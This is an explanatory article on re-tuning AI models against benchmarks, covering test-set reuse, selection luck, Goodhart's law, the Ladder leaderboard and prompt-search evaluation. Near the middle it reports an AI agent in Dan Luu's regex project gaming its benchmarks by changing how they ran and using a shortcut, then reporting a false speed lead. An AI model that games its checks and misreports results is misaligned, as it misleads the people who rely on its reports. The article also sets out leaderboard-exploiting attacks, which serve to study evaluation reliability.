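# Re-tuning AI models to raise benchmark scores without rechecking real-world performance

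## What re-tuning against a known benchmark is, and three sources of a higher score

A benchmark is a standardised test for an AI model. It has a fixed set of tasks and a metric, which is a rule for turning the model's answers into a score, such as the percentage correct. Benchmark scores influence both research and purchasing. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces a long slump in AI research partly to poor results on a US defence agency's speech benchmark in 1987, and the revival to a neural network's win on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012. AI companies now promote new models with benchmark scores, and other companies use the scores to decide what to buy, as Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) observes of coding tools.

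Re-tuning means changing a model, its prompt or its settings to raise its score on a benchmark after the developer has seen that score. Publishing the new score is republication. Re-tuning is common and often useful. It becomes a problem when nobody checks whether the model also got better at the work people use it for, because a score can rise for reasons unrelated to that work.

### The collections of data involved

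In an invented example, a company sells an assistant that answers billing questions from an electricity supplier's customers. The model's training data included several thousand old customer conversations. The engineers compared versions of the model on a validation set, a few hundred questions they had kept out of training for this purpose. A public benchmark scores every assistant on the same fixed test set of 500 billing questions with agreed answers. This assistant gets 350 right, and the company publishes a score of 70%.

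The company lacks two other collections that matter. A fresh test set would contain new questions of the same kind, written by the same people under the same rules and never used in tuning. A real-world sample would contain enquiries that customers sent to the live assistant. The company would also keep these out of tuning, and would judge each one by whether the customer's billing problem was solved, regardless of whether the reply matched a reference answer.

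*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* gives the classic recipe for a benchmark: "Anything goes on the training set. Rank models on the test set." A validation set and a test set may contain the same kind of items, but people use them differently. Once a developer chooses between versions by their test scores, the test set is being used as a validation set. Researchers routinely do this. Organisers often withhold the official test answers, so people tune and report on the same public portion, according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026). For the language model RoBERTa in 2019, developers kept the saved version with the highest validation accuracy and reported its accuracy on those same items.

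### The loop, step by step

After the billing company publishes its score of 70%, an engineer there reads through the 150 failures. In many, the assistant gets the rule wrong for refunds after a customer moves house. In others, the answer is right but the assistant wrote a date in a format that the scoring program rejects. The engineer adds training examples about refunds, puts a line about dates into the prompt and adjusts a setting that controls how varied the answers are. The engineer scores each altered version, or variant, on the same 500 questions, keeps it only if the score went up, and repeats the process. After 30 variants, the best one scores 78%, and the company publishes that score.

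No single step looks wrong, but the team is now using the same 500 questions both to pick the winning model and to measure it. According to a post on one of Google's blogs about machine learning competitions, as soon as a team changes its model in response to a score on held-out data, the model depends on that data, which breaks the method's basic assumption that the two are independent. The team's public score can then keep improving while the model's true performance does not.

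Reading the failures probably makes the dependence stronger, since the engineer learns which questions went wrong as well as how many. Some theory supports this concern. People can reuse a benchmark safely, according to a familiar explanation, because they respond mainly to clear improvements on the previous best score, which passes little information from the test set to the model. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) finds that this protection can weaken when a benchmark gives separate scores for several tasks, because a model can then be the best so far in many ways. That result concerns scores per task, and an engineer who reads individual wrong answers has more detail to work with.

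### Splitting the rise into three parts

Three quantities help to sort out where the extra eight points came from. Let S be the score on the test set, B the score one would expect on fresh items of the same kind, and R the success rate in actual use. The US standards agency draws the line between S and B in similar terms: NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice, separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on the particular questions in a benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Neither of these is R. Writing Δ for the change from the old version to the re-tuned one,

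ΔS = (ΔS − ΔB) + (ΔB − ΔR) + ΔR

The test-set gain, ΔS − ΔB, is the part of the rise that disappears on a fresh test set. The benchmark-specific gain, ΔB − ΔR, remains on fresh items but not in real-world use. The real gain is ΔR.

Suppose that in the billing case S rose from 70 to 78, B from 70 to 75, and R from 62 to 64. The published rise of 8 points then consists of 3 points of test-set gain, 3 points of benchmark-specific gain and 2 points of real gain. The test-set gain arose because some of the 30 variants happened to suit these 500 questions, and perhaps also because a few of the new refund examples were close copies of test questions. Such copies would be contamination, the presence of benchmark items or their answers in a model's training data. The benchmark-specific gain came from the instruction about dates, which helps on both old and new questions scored by the same program.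 It didn't help customers, who never minded how the assistant wrote a date. The real gain came from the corrected refund rule, which helps customers who move house.

The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any numbers. If R had fallen by one point while B rose by five, the real gain would be minus one point and the benchmark-specific gain would be six. But the subtraction is meaningful only if S, B and R are measured on a common scale, such as the percentage of cases handled correctly. If the supplier records only complaints per thousand customers, ΔB − ΔR has no meaning, although a change in complaints is still worth knowing. Even two percentages may not be comparable, for instance if "solved" is a much easier standard to meet than "agrees with the reference answer". In that case, the sign of ΔR is more trustworthy than the exact size of the benchmark-specific gain.

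Each part of the gain needs its own check. Running the old and new versions on a fresh test set gives an estimate of ΔB, and the amount by which it falls short of ΔS is the test-set gain. Fresh benchmark questions can't reveal the benchmark-specific gain, because the date instruction works just as well on those. Finding that gain requires a real-world sample, which gives ΔR. A developer who has only the real-world sample can still learn how much of the published rise is missing in use, but not whether luck or the peculiarities of the benchmark account for it. Both checks have to include the old version. New questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, so a score of 75% for the new version alone doesn't show how much it improved.

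### How much luck the best of many variants carries

Part of the test-set gain follows from arithmetic alone. Assume that every variant has a true accuracy of 70%, so that re-tuning has achieved nothing. The score on 500 questions will still wobble around 70, because another draw of 500 questions would have suited a given variant slightly better or worse. The standard error, the typical size of that wobble, is

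√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.0205, or about 2.05 percentage points.

For one variant scored once, the errors average out at zero. The highest of K scores is different, because the engineer has picked it for being high. If the errors are independent and roughly follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve, the winner's score exceeds its true accuracy on average by 2.05 × m(K), where m(K) is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the exact formula, which for the maximum reduces to

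m(K) = K ∫ x Φ(x)^(K−1) φ(x) dx

with φ the standard normal density, Φ its cumulative distribution, and the integral running over all x. This comes to about 1.54 for 10 variants, 2.04 for 30 and 2.51 for 100.

| Equally good variants tried | Average excess in the best score, independent errors | Average excess, scores correlated at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 points | 1.6 points |
| 30 | 4.2 points | 2.1 points |
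| 100 | 5.1 points | 2.6 points |

The right-hand column is usually more realistic, because all the variants answer the same 500 questions and most are small edits of one another. If the questions happen to be easy, every variant's score rises, which doesn't help any one variant win. Picking the highest score selects only for luck specific to each variant. With a correlation of 0.75 between any two scores, that luck accounts for a quarter of the variance and so half of the standard error, which halves the excess. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed that results for equally correlated variables follow from the independent case in this way. Two variants at 70% with independent results would disagree (one right, the other wrong) on about 210 of the 500 questions, which is hard to imagine after a change to a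 prompt. At a correlation of 0.75, they would disagree on about 52.

The excess grows slowly with the number of variants and shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so a test set of 2,000 items would halve every figure in the table. The calculation assumes that all the variants are equally good. If some really are better, the engineer tends to pick one of those, and luck accounts for less of the winning margin. The calculation also assumes that the engineer chooses blindly among finished variants. An engineer who has read the failures and written training examples to match can produce a test-set gain well above anything in the table.

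Measured effects vary. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a consistent upward bias when researchers report a tuned winner's own score, whereas *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, covering more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, found little evidence of substantial harm from reusing test sets. Even a small excess can matter when the competition is close. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that also has 500 tasks, and estimated that picking the leader from 173 entries had inflated the top score of 79.2% by about 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, 7 of them by less than 0.9 points. This inflation comes from sampling noise in the ranked scores, so it occurs even without re-tuning, and Xu and colleagues point out that keeping the questions secret would not remove it.

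### Goodhart's law

The general principle, known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models this as M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. For a benchmark, M is S and G is R, so ξ is the difference between S and B plus the difference between B and R.

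How much harm follows depends on the distribution of ξ. If it is normal, the law holds only in a very weak form. The luck in the table above is roughly this case, since the winner's score is too high but choosing the winner does not make the product worse. If ξ has a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's, meaning that huge discrepancies are more common than huge successes, then among the very highest values of M, a higher M goes with a lower G.

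*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a similar contrast between two mechanisms. "Regressional" Goodhart occurs wherever a proxy and a goal correlate imperfectly, and selection luck is an example. In "extremal" Goodhart, hard optimisation pushes a system out of the range in which the correlation held. This could happen to the billing assistant if the scoring program only checks that the correct rule appears somewhere in the answer. Among ordinary variants, those that mention the right rule more often also help more customers. But a variant tuned hard enough might recite every refund rule in every reply, which would score very well but confuse customers. It would score just as well on a fresh test set if the same program did the scoring.

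### Honest re-tuning and cheating

Cheating on a benchmark means getting the score in a way that the developer knows, or should know, bypasses the task. Examples include deliberately training on the test answers, writing special code for particular test items, and altering the scoring program. In honest re-tuning, the developer does none of this and sincerely tries to improve the model with each change, but the published score can still be wrong.

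Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, documented such an error in their own work. They had built ORCETRA, a small program that tries many predictive models on a table of data and returns the best one it finds within a time limit. It scored every candidate on the test data and reported the highest score, while the two rival systems chose their models on training data and used the test data once. ORCETRA had appeared to win on 59.4% of the 143 datasets that Zhang and Zhao later re-ran. After they moved selection to a validation set and enforced equal computing time, it won on 34.3%, and its lead over either rival was no longer statistically significant. Most of the drop came from enforcing the time limit, which ORCETRA had been overrunning. Selecting on the test data had by itself added 4.8 percentage points to the win rate. It had inflated accuracy by at most 0.27 points, about a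 fifth of what a rough formula for independent errors predicts, because the candidates were scored on the same test rows.

The error went unnoticed because it looked like a modest real improvement. As Zhang and Zhao note, it produced a plausible small edge across hundreds of datasets. The billing company's engineer would also find it hard to tell a lucky rise from a real one. The engineer remembers a sensible reason for every change that was kept, and the announcement leaves out the 29 discarded variants. People also tend to stop looking for bugs once a score rises, though they would look for them if it fell.

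Honest over-tuning and cheating can occur together, even when the person in charge wants neither. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, the programmer Dan Luu describes leaving an AI agent for a month to build a regex engine, software that finds patterns in text, with instructions not to overfit to the benchmark suite it was working on. The agent reported that its engine was 1.4 times as fast as a leading one. On a different set of benchmarks, it was about ten times slower than that rival, excluding cases that took too long to finish. Those benchmarks were of a different kind, so the gap combines test-set gain and benchmark-specific gain. They revealed the over-tuning but not the cheating, which Luu discovered later, after an inspection of the test code. The agent had changed how the original benchmarks ran, and with that change undone, the engine was 1.5 times slower than its rival even on those.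 Another shortcut returned a count of matches without reading the text.

### When re-tuning is sound engineering

Most software improves when people find failures and fix them, and the corrected refund rule is a good change however the engineer found the problem. Tuning to a narrow set of cases can also be right if those cases are the actual job. Luu suggests that a specialised regex engine could be reasonable for someone with a particular workload, even if it performs worse than the standard engine overall. The benchmark then nearly matches the real use, so little of any gain can be specific to the benchmark.

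Sometimes the old score was too low. The assistant had the dates right but lost marks for their format, so the new prompt corrected a fault in the measurement. The rise still counts as benchmark-specific because nothing changed for customers, but the later score may be more accurate. Evaluators deliberately adjust prompts in this way when they want to measure the most a model can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, says evaluators may adjust prompts over successive runs to reduce refusals or help a model understand the task, but should record what they changed, why, and how the results changed.

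It also asks them to tune on data separate from the data used for the final score, and calls failure to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in this kind of work. As a starting point, it suggests using a handful of items for exploration, 70 to 80% of the benchmark for tuning, and 20 to 30% for a single evaluation at the end. For the billing benchmark, that would leave 100 to 150 questions for the reported score. The luck of picking the best variant would no longer inflate that score, but its standard error would be about 4 points instead of 2. The date instruction would still raise the score on the held-back questions, so the benchmark-specific gain would remain. If the engineer also reads the failures on those questions and starts another round of tuning, the next published score will need new held-back questions.

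## Experiments on reusing a test set

In October 2026 Matteo Fregonara, Tom Viering and Jan van Gemert of Delft University of Technology measured how much of the gain on a test set comes from choosing the best variant by its test score. For *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, they trained 36,000 models and chose the best ones once with the test scores and once without them.

### How much test-set tuning adds

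The experiment covered five benchmarks. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs that a model sorts into ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. MNIST-1D is a miniature benchmark built for controlled experiments. The other three are language tasks. RTE tests whether one sentence follows from another, MRPC tests whether two sentences mean the same thing, and CoLA tests whether a sentence is grammatical. For each benchmark, the researchers tuned the hyperparameters of eight model designs. Hyperparameters are settings that a developer fixes before training starts, such as how large a step the model takes after each batch of examples.

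In each run, they drew a training set at random from the benchmark's pool of examples and split the leftover examples into two equal halves, a validation set and a test set. They drew 30 variants of the settings at random, trained a model with each, and scored all 30 on both halves. They then compared the variant with the best validation score, λ_val, and the variant with the best test score, λ_test. Writing A(λ, D) for the accuracy of variant λ on data D, the gap is

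Δ = A(λ_test, D_test) − A(λ_val, D_test)

They did this 30 times for every design, with a new split each time, which makes 8 × 30 × 30 = 7,200 models per benchmark.

The gap can't be negative, since λ_test has the highest test score by definition. It also isolates the test-set gain. The two halves are the same size and came from a random split, so neither is better for finding good settings. On average, the two chosen variants should therefore do equally well on new examples, and any advantage λ_test has on the test half is due to luck.

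| Benchmark | Test examples per run | Average gap in points, smallest and largest of eight designs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| CoLA | about 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 |
| MRPC | about 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 |
| MNIST-1D | about 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 |
| RTE | about 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 |

Small test sets produced large gaps, as one would expect from luck. The RTE gaps averaged 1.8 points across the eight designs. If 30 equally good variants had independent errors, the best would gain roughly 4 points, more than twice that average. In 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs the gap was zero, nearly always because both rules had picked the same model.

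Fregonara and colleagues judge the effect real but mild, partly because it was usually smaller than ordinary noise. For 35 of the 40 combinations of design and benchmark, the average gap was below the run-to-run standard deviation of the validation-tuned score. That comparison is valid but incomplete, because noise is equally likely to raise or lower a score, while tuning on the test set only raises it. A developer who republishes several times gets that increase each time.

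They also tested the models on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 new images that other researchers had collected in the same way as the original ones. The validation-tuned models averaged 86.16% and the test-tuned models 86.12%, so the test-tuned models' small advantage on CIFAR-10 didn't carry over. Both groups had scored around 94% on the original images, so both dropped by nearly 8 points, more than 60 times the average gain of about 0.12 points from tuning on the test set. Anyone who had scored only the test-tuned models on CIFAR-10.1 might have blamed the whole drop on tuning on the test set.

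The researchers also compared choosing a model by its test score with training it on the test set. When they trained models directly on the test examples, the best ones scored between 98.9% and 100% on every benchmark. Choosing among 30 variants by test score closed at most 9.6% of the gap to those scores. Training on the test set can therefore inflate a score far more than this kind of selection can.

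### When only one developer re-tunes

When a company republishes a benchmark comparison, it often re-tunes only its own model and puts the new score next to its rivals' old ones. Fregonara and colleagues simulated this by tuning one design on the test set while its competitors kept their validation-tuned scores. Of the 40 designs, 18 overtook at least one rival they had trailed. On CIFAR-10 only one of eight did, because the designs' scores were too far apart for such small gains to change the ranking.

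When every design tuned on the test set, all the scores rose by similar amounts and their order barely changed. Only 2 of the 40 moved above another, and both swapped places with a neighbour in the ranking that the experiment couldn't reliably tell apart from them. The gap was 0.30 points on MRPC, where the run-to-run standard deviation was 1.34, and 0.14 points on CoLA, where it was 0.88. The top design stayed the same on all five benchmarks.

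The one-sided comparison was a deliberate worst case, since real competitors have often tuned on the test set too. But one-sided cases do occur. The paper cites a 2026 audit by Koleiev and colleagues, in which a single model deliberately tuned on test data reached the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting the properties of drugs. The Delft researchers don't want to make test-set tuning normal, but they want people who do it to say so, which would let others compare test-tuned models with each other.

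The experiment's main limitation is its use of random search, a weak way to tune. The researchers drew each variant without regard to earlier scores, whereas an engineer looks at the last result before choosing the next change. They expect that manual tuning, or automated methods that learn from earlier scores, could produce larger gaps. When they repeated the experiment for one MNIST-1D design with 100 variants and a test set of 10,000 examples, the gap stayed small, but those variants were random too. The study covers only image and text classification, and 30 runs per design is the minimum for such comparisons, so the results for individual designs are uncertain.

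### Why rankings outlast scores

Earlier researchers had looked for the same damage in benchmarks that people had spent years tuning models on by hand. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger image benchmark, by repeating the original collection procedure as closely as they could. According to Fregonara and colleagues, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 test set and by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet one.

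Those drops more likely occurred because the new images were slightly harder than because developers had fitted their models to the old ones over the years. If developers had done that, the newest models should have lost the most, because they built on the longest series of earlier scores. Instead, the order of the models held, and each point gained on the old images corresponded to more than a point on the new ones.

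Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, offers a cleaner test. Entrants see their scores on one set of hidden answers throughout a contest, and a second set, used only once, decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two rankings and found little overfitting. Both sets come from the same data, so harder items can't confuse the comparison as they did with the new ImageNet images. The result is therefore good evidence that ordinary competitors, responding to their scores over weeks or months, do limited damage to a test set.

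Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and a co-author of the Kaggle study, argues in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that model rankings replicate "to a surprising degree" but absolute scores don't. Models that rank high on CIFAR-10 tend to rank high on ImageNet, and the ImageNet order transfers to many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that is similar to ImageNet in size but otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that the real contribution of benchmarks to science is their rankings.

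This is only partly reassuring for a republished score. If the billing company's assistant's score rises from 70% to 78%, the replications give some reason to expect that the new version would also beat the old one on fresh questions, but little reason to trust the 78% itself, which a customer needs in order to estimate how many enquiries will go wrong.

Hardt also thinks language models have made rankings less dependable. Nobody outside the developer knows what a model was trained on, so a weaker model may rank higher because its training prepared it better for the test. Language models also do many tasks, and benchmarks combine the results into one ranking. Adding a few weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can change the order of the leaders, even though the leaders themselves haven't changed.

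### Why repeated scoring defeats ordinary error bounds

Theorists had expected worse than the Kaggle results. Suppose a developer fixes k models before anyone looks at the test set, which has n items. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how far the scores can stray from the models' true accuracy:

Pr(at least one score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

The number of models has little effect on the margin of error here. With 10,000 test items and 95% confidence, the scores of 1,000 models all lie within 2.3 points of their true values. For a million models, the margin is 3.0 points.

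The guarantee holds only for models fixed before anyone looks at the scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, consider the adaptive case, in which each new model may depend on the scores of earlier ones. The second model could then be any that the developer would have built in response to some possible first score, and an error bound has to cover all of them. A score on 10,000 items can take 10,001 values, so two rounds allow about 100 million possible score histories, and the number grows exponentially with more rounds. As a result, the worst-case error over k rounds grows like √k, compared with only √(log k) for k models fixed in advance.

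A simple attack shows that this is more than a weakness of the proof. Imagine a competition with 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers. An entrant who knows nothing submits 400 lists of random guesses, and about half of them score slightly above 50% by luck. The entrant keeps those and submits a final list that takes their majority vote on each question. Each kept list is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages, so the final list scores about 57%. The best single list of the 400 would score only about 52%. On fresh questions, both methods would score about 50%.

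The attacker used the earlier scores only once, to decide which lists to keep. The attack was strong because it combined hundreds of tiny improvements. Ordinary developers mostly discard improvements that small, which may be why Kaggle's rankings remained reliable.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt turned that difference into a rule for running a leaderboard. The organiser chooses a step size η, say one percentage point, and tracks each team's lowest published error rate. For every submission the procedure is:

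1. Compute the submission's error rate on the hidden test set.
2. If it beats the team's record by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η, publish it, and make it the new record.
3. Otherwise, show the old record again.

Suppose a team's lowest error rate so far is 30%. If it submits a model with an error rate of 29.4%, the board still shows 30%, so the team can't tell whether the new model was slightly better or much worse. A model with an error rate of 28.7% improves on the record by at least the required step, so the board shows 29%.

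The majority-vote attack now fails because random lists that are half a point better than chance all get the same reply, which leaves the attacker with too little information. The proof again counts histories. An error rate can't fall below zero, so with steps of one point a record can improve only about a hundred times, however many models the team submits. All the other replies repeat what the team already knew. A list of when the record fell and the values it fell to therefore describes the whole history. That list takes roughly (1/η) · log(k/η) bits, whereas ordinary scoring needs a number of bits proportional to k.

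Choosing η involves a trade-off. Large steps make the published score coarse. Small steps allow more records, and so more leakage about the hidden answers. Coarseness adds an error of about η and leakage adds about √(log(kn)/(ηn)). Setting the two equal gives the best step size and the Ladder's guarantee:

largest error ≤ O((log(kn)/n)^(1/3))

The guarantee holds for any strategy the entrant might use. However, the error shrinks only with the cube root of the test set's size, so halving the error takes about eight times as many items, compared with four times as many for models fixed in advance. Blum and Hardt also proved that no leaderboard can get the error below the order of √(log(k)/n), even when nobody adapts to the scores.

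Unlike ordinary scoring, the Ladder estimates only the score of the best model so far. Blum and Hardt had to accept this limit because other researchers had shown, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, that no efficient method can give accurate scores for many more than n² adaptively chosen models.

Blum and Hardt tested a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size based on whether an improvement is statistically significant. Under attack, Kaggle's usual scoring quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder's estimates were only slightly biased. On real submissions from a Kaggle contest about photo quality, which had seen little overfitting, the two methods produced nearly the same leaderboard, with no statistically significant differences. The Ladder therefore changed little for honest entrants, and its value was in protecting against attackers.

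Most competitions use a cruder protection, limiting how often each team may submit. In 2015 ImageNet's organisers, who kept the test answers on their own server, allowed two submissions a week. That June they announced that a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months, about four times what the rule allowed. They barred the team from submitting for a year. With ImageNet's 100,000 test images and an error rate near 5%, picking the best of 200 attempts would improve a score by less than 0.2 points through luck, so the extra attempts don't prove that Baidu's model was worse than its score. But the leading teams were then only a few tenths of a point apart.

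Multiple accounts would also weaken the Ladder, since each account has its own record and gets its own feedback. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so thirty accounts would require roughly thirty times as many items. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version that keeps one record for each rank on the board instead of one for each team, so opening new accounts brings no advantage.

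None of this limits a developer that has the test questions and answers in-house, as the billing company does, because it can see every variant's exact score. It could still follow the Ladder's rule voluntarily and ignore any increase smaller than a step fixed beforehand.

### When a benchmark has many criteria

The Ladder assumes a single score. Modern benchmarks for language models often report separate results for several tasks, and users weight these differently. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (September 2026), Youssef Allouah and John Duchi of Stanford University worked out how this affects the test set size a leaderboard needs.

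Suppose three models are submitted in turn to a benchmark with two tasks. The first fails 10% of task one and 90% of task two, the second fails 40% of each, and the third fails 90% of task one and 10% of task two. The second model sets a record on the plain average and the third does not, so a Ladder would reveal nothing about the third. But for a user who cares only about task two, the third model is the best yet. A leaderboard that serves this user has to publish its result, and every published result leaks some information about the hidden answers. The number of ways to be the best grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

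Allouah and Duchi asked how many test items a leaderboard needs, in the worst case, to track the best of k submissions at a fixed accuracy under every possible weighting of the criteria. The number is of order log k for any fixed number of criteria, but it rises to order √k once the number of criteria reaches the order of log k. Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32. The leaderboard still needs order √k items even if it reveals only which model is approximately the best and no scores. It needs far fewer if users may compare models on only one criterion at a time.

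They then attacked archived results from four real language-model benchmarks, without training any model. They picked two models with complementary strengths and built thousands of "routers", each of which sends every question to one model or the other according to a fixed random rule. After seeing the feedback, they built a final router that sends each question to the model chosen by most of the rules that did well. This is the same vote as in the guessing game, with two language models in place of yes and no.

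The attack ran under two kinds of feedback. Under total-score feedback, the attacker saw a score only if it set a new overall record. Under per-task feedback, the attacker saw a router's task scores unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on at least one. In the table, the score gap is the 90th percentile, across 250 trials, of each trial's largest difference between the best published score and the best score on held-out questions. A false winner is a final router that ranked first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

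| Benchmark (criteria) | Submissions | Score gap in points, per-task / total-score | False winners, per-task / total-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities (5) | 32,768 | 6.4 / 3.9 | 93% / 56% |
| LiveBench (6) | 2,048 | 10.5 / 7.2 | 88% / 76% |
| HELM Lite (10) | 32,768 | 4.6 / 2.0 | 99% / 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard (6) | 32,768 | 11.9 / 3.5 | 100% / 61% |

No final router came first on the held-out questions in any trial. The amount of feedback explains much of the difference between the two conditions. On HELM Lite, the per-task attacker saw the results of about 13,000 routers in an average trial, and the total-score attacker saw almost none. LiveBench was vulnerable even to total-score feedback, probably because its reused portion had only 204 questions.

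Requiring a minimum improvement, as the Ladder does, reduced false winners. On HELM Capabilities, when the attacker saw a router's results only if the router improved by more than half a point under some weighting, false winners fell to 67% with per-task feedback and 8% with total scores. Larger minimums reduced false winners further but began to hide real improvements.

Allouah and Duchi show that a weakness exists but leave open how often it arises in ordinary development. Developers don't improve products by submitting 32,768 random routers. But the reassuring studies of ImageNet and Kaggle looked at benchmarks with one main score, so they can't settle the question for benchmarks with ten.

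### Preparing for the type of test

Everything so far concerns test-set gain, which a fresh test set exposes. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied a practice that a fresh test set would not reveal, which they call "training on the test task". It means using knowledge of a benchmark's type of question during training, for example by adding many multiple-choice questions to the training data. It involves no test items, and they don't regard it as misconduct.

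They took 53 language models and two benchmarks: MMLU, which tests knowledge through multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K, which consists of mathematical word problems. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023 and fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is the amount of computation used in training, c is the point at which performance starts to rise above chance, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. It came to about 7 points on MMLU and 17 on GSM8K.

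Next they fine-tuned every model, which means training it a little further, on the same relevant examples, about 100,000 for MMLU and 600,000 for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to 0.5 points on MMLU and 0.1 on GSM8K, and neither difference was statistically significant. The older models improved a great deal, some of them from the level of random guessing. The newer ones improved much less, as would be expected if they had already been trained on similar examples.

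Two further experiments support that reading. In the first, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned a randomly chosen half of the older models. That half gained a lead of 9 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, close to the newer models' real lead, and lost it once the other half received the same training. In the second, they changed only the question format of two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. Newer and older models differed by about a point or less in the usual format, where a model never sees a list of lettered options. The newer models led by 11 to 12 points when the same questions were multiple choice. Memorised answers would have helped in both formats, so the lead on MMLU probably reflects practice with the format.

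Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring benchmark-specific gain, since practice with the format would help just as much on new multiple-choice questions. But the study didn't observe anyone using the models. Practice with multiple-choice questions is worth little to someone who wants help drafting a letter, but 600,000 mathematical examples may teach a model some mathematics, which would be a real gain for a user who needs calculations done. The study shows that older models could catch up with newer ones through relatively little training for the task.

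It also qualifies the rule that rankings stay reliable longer than scores. Some model families looked better designed than others, but the advantage disappeared once all of them had received the same preparation. As in the Delft experiment, the ranking was misleading when only some competitors had prepared and became reliable again when all of them had. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them. This requires considerable computing power and suitable training examples, which for many tasks are expensive or don't exist.

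## Automated tuning by prompt search and by AI agents

The Delft experiment tried settings at random, and the researchers expected larger gaps from methods that learn from earlier scores. Prompt-search programs can work that way. They write several candidate prompts for a language model, score each one on benchmark items, use the results to choose or write the next batch, and stop at a fixed computing limit. The search changes only the instructions and worked examples the model receives, not the model itself.

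Automation removes the main limit on the number of variants, which is the engineer's time. The billing company's engineer tried 30, but a program given five wordings for each of four parts of a prompt can assemble 625 without writing anything new. If 30 variants are equally good and their scores on the 500 billing questions are correlated at 0.75, the best score exceeds their true performance by 2.1 points on average. With 1,000 such variants, the excess rises to 3.3 points. Scoring each prompt on only 50 questions to save money has a larger effect, more than tripling both figures.

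### SIREN and the winner's own score

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* tested ways to report the result of a prompt search. It searched for good prompts for eleven open-weight models, which anyone can download, using one program that searched at random and another that used DSPy, a toolkit for optimising prompts. The questions came from the Math and Law parts of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. With four computing budgets, this made 176 combinations, 44 for each pairing of subject and program.

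Each search produced a shortlist of prompts. The usual next step is to score the whole shortlist on a pool of questions and report the highest score. The researchers propose a procedure called SIREN instead:

1. Freeze the shortlist, so that no new prompts can enter.
2. Take a pool of questions that the search never used and split it at random into two halves.
3. Score every prompt on the first half and turn the scores into weights. A prompt with score s gets a weight proportional to exp(s/τ), where a smaller τ favours the top scorers more strongly. The experiments used τ = 1.
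4. Score every prompt on the second half and take the weighted average of those scores.
5. Repeat this for ten random splits and average the results.
6. Randomly reweight the questions 2,000 times to estimate how much the answer would vary with a different pool. The search itself doesn't have to run again.

Steps 3 and 4 use different questions, so a prompt that scored well by chance on the first half has no advantage on the second. SIREN uses weights instead of picking one winner because a single question can change which prompt comes first when two are nearly tied, and ordinary error bars don't account for this. In simulations, confidence intervals based on picking one winner contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% with weights.

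The researchers then compared both methods with a reference value for each tuned system. They also checked whether each method correctly showed if tuning had beaten the default prompt.

| Subject and search method | Winner's own score minus reference, in points | Winner's score right about tuning | SIREN right about tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, random search | +3.1 | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Math, DSPy | +1.4 | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
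| Law, random search | +1.9 | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.0 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% on Math with its default prompt. At one budget, DSPy's winning prompt scored 21.4%, an apparent gain of 1.8 points, but its reference score was 19.3%, a loss of 0.3 points from the default.

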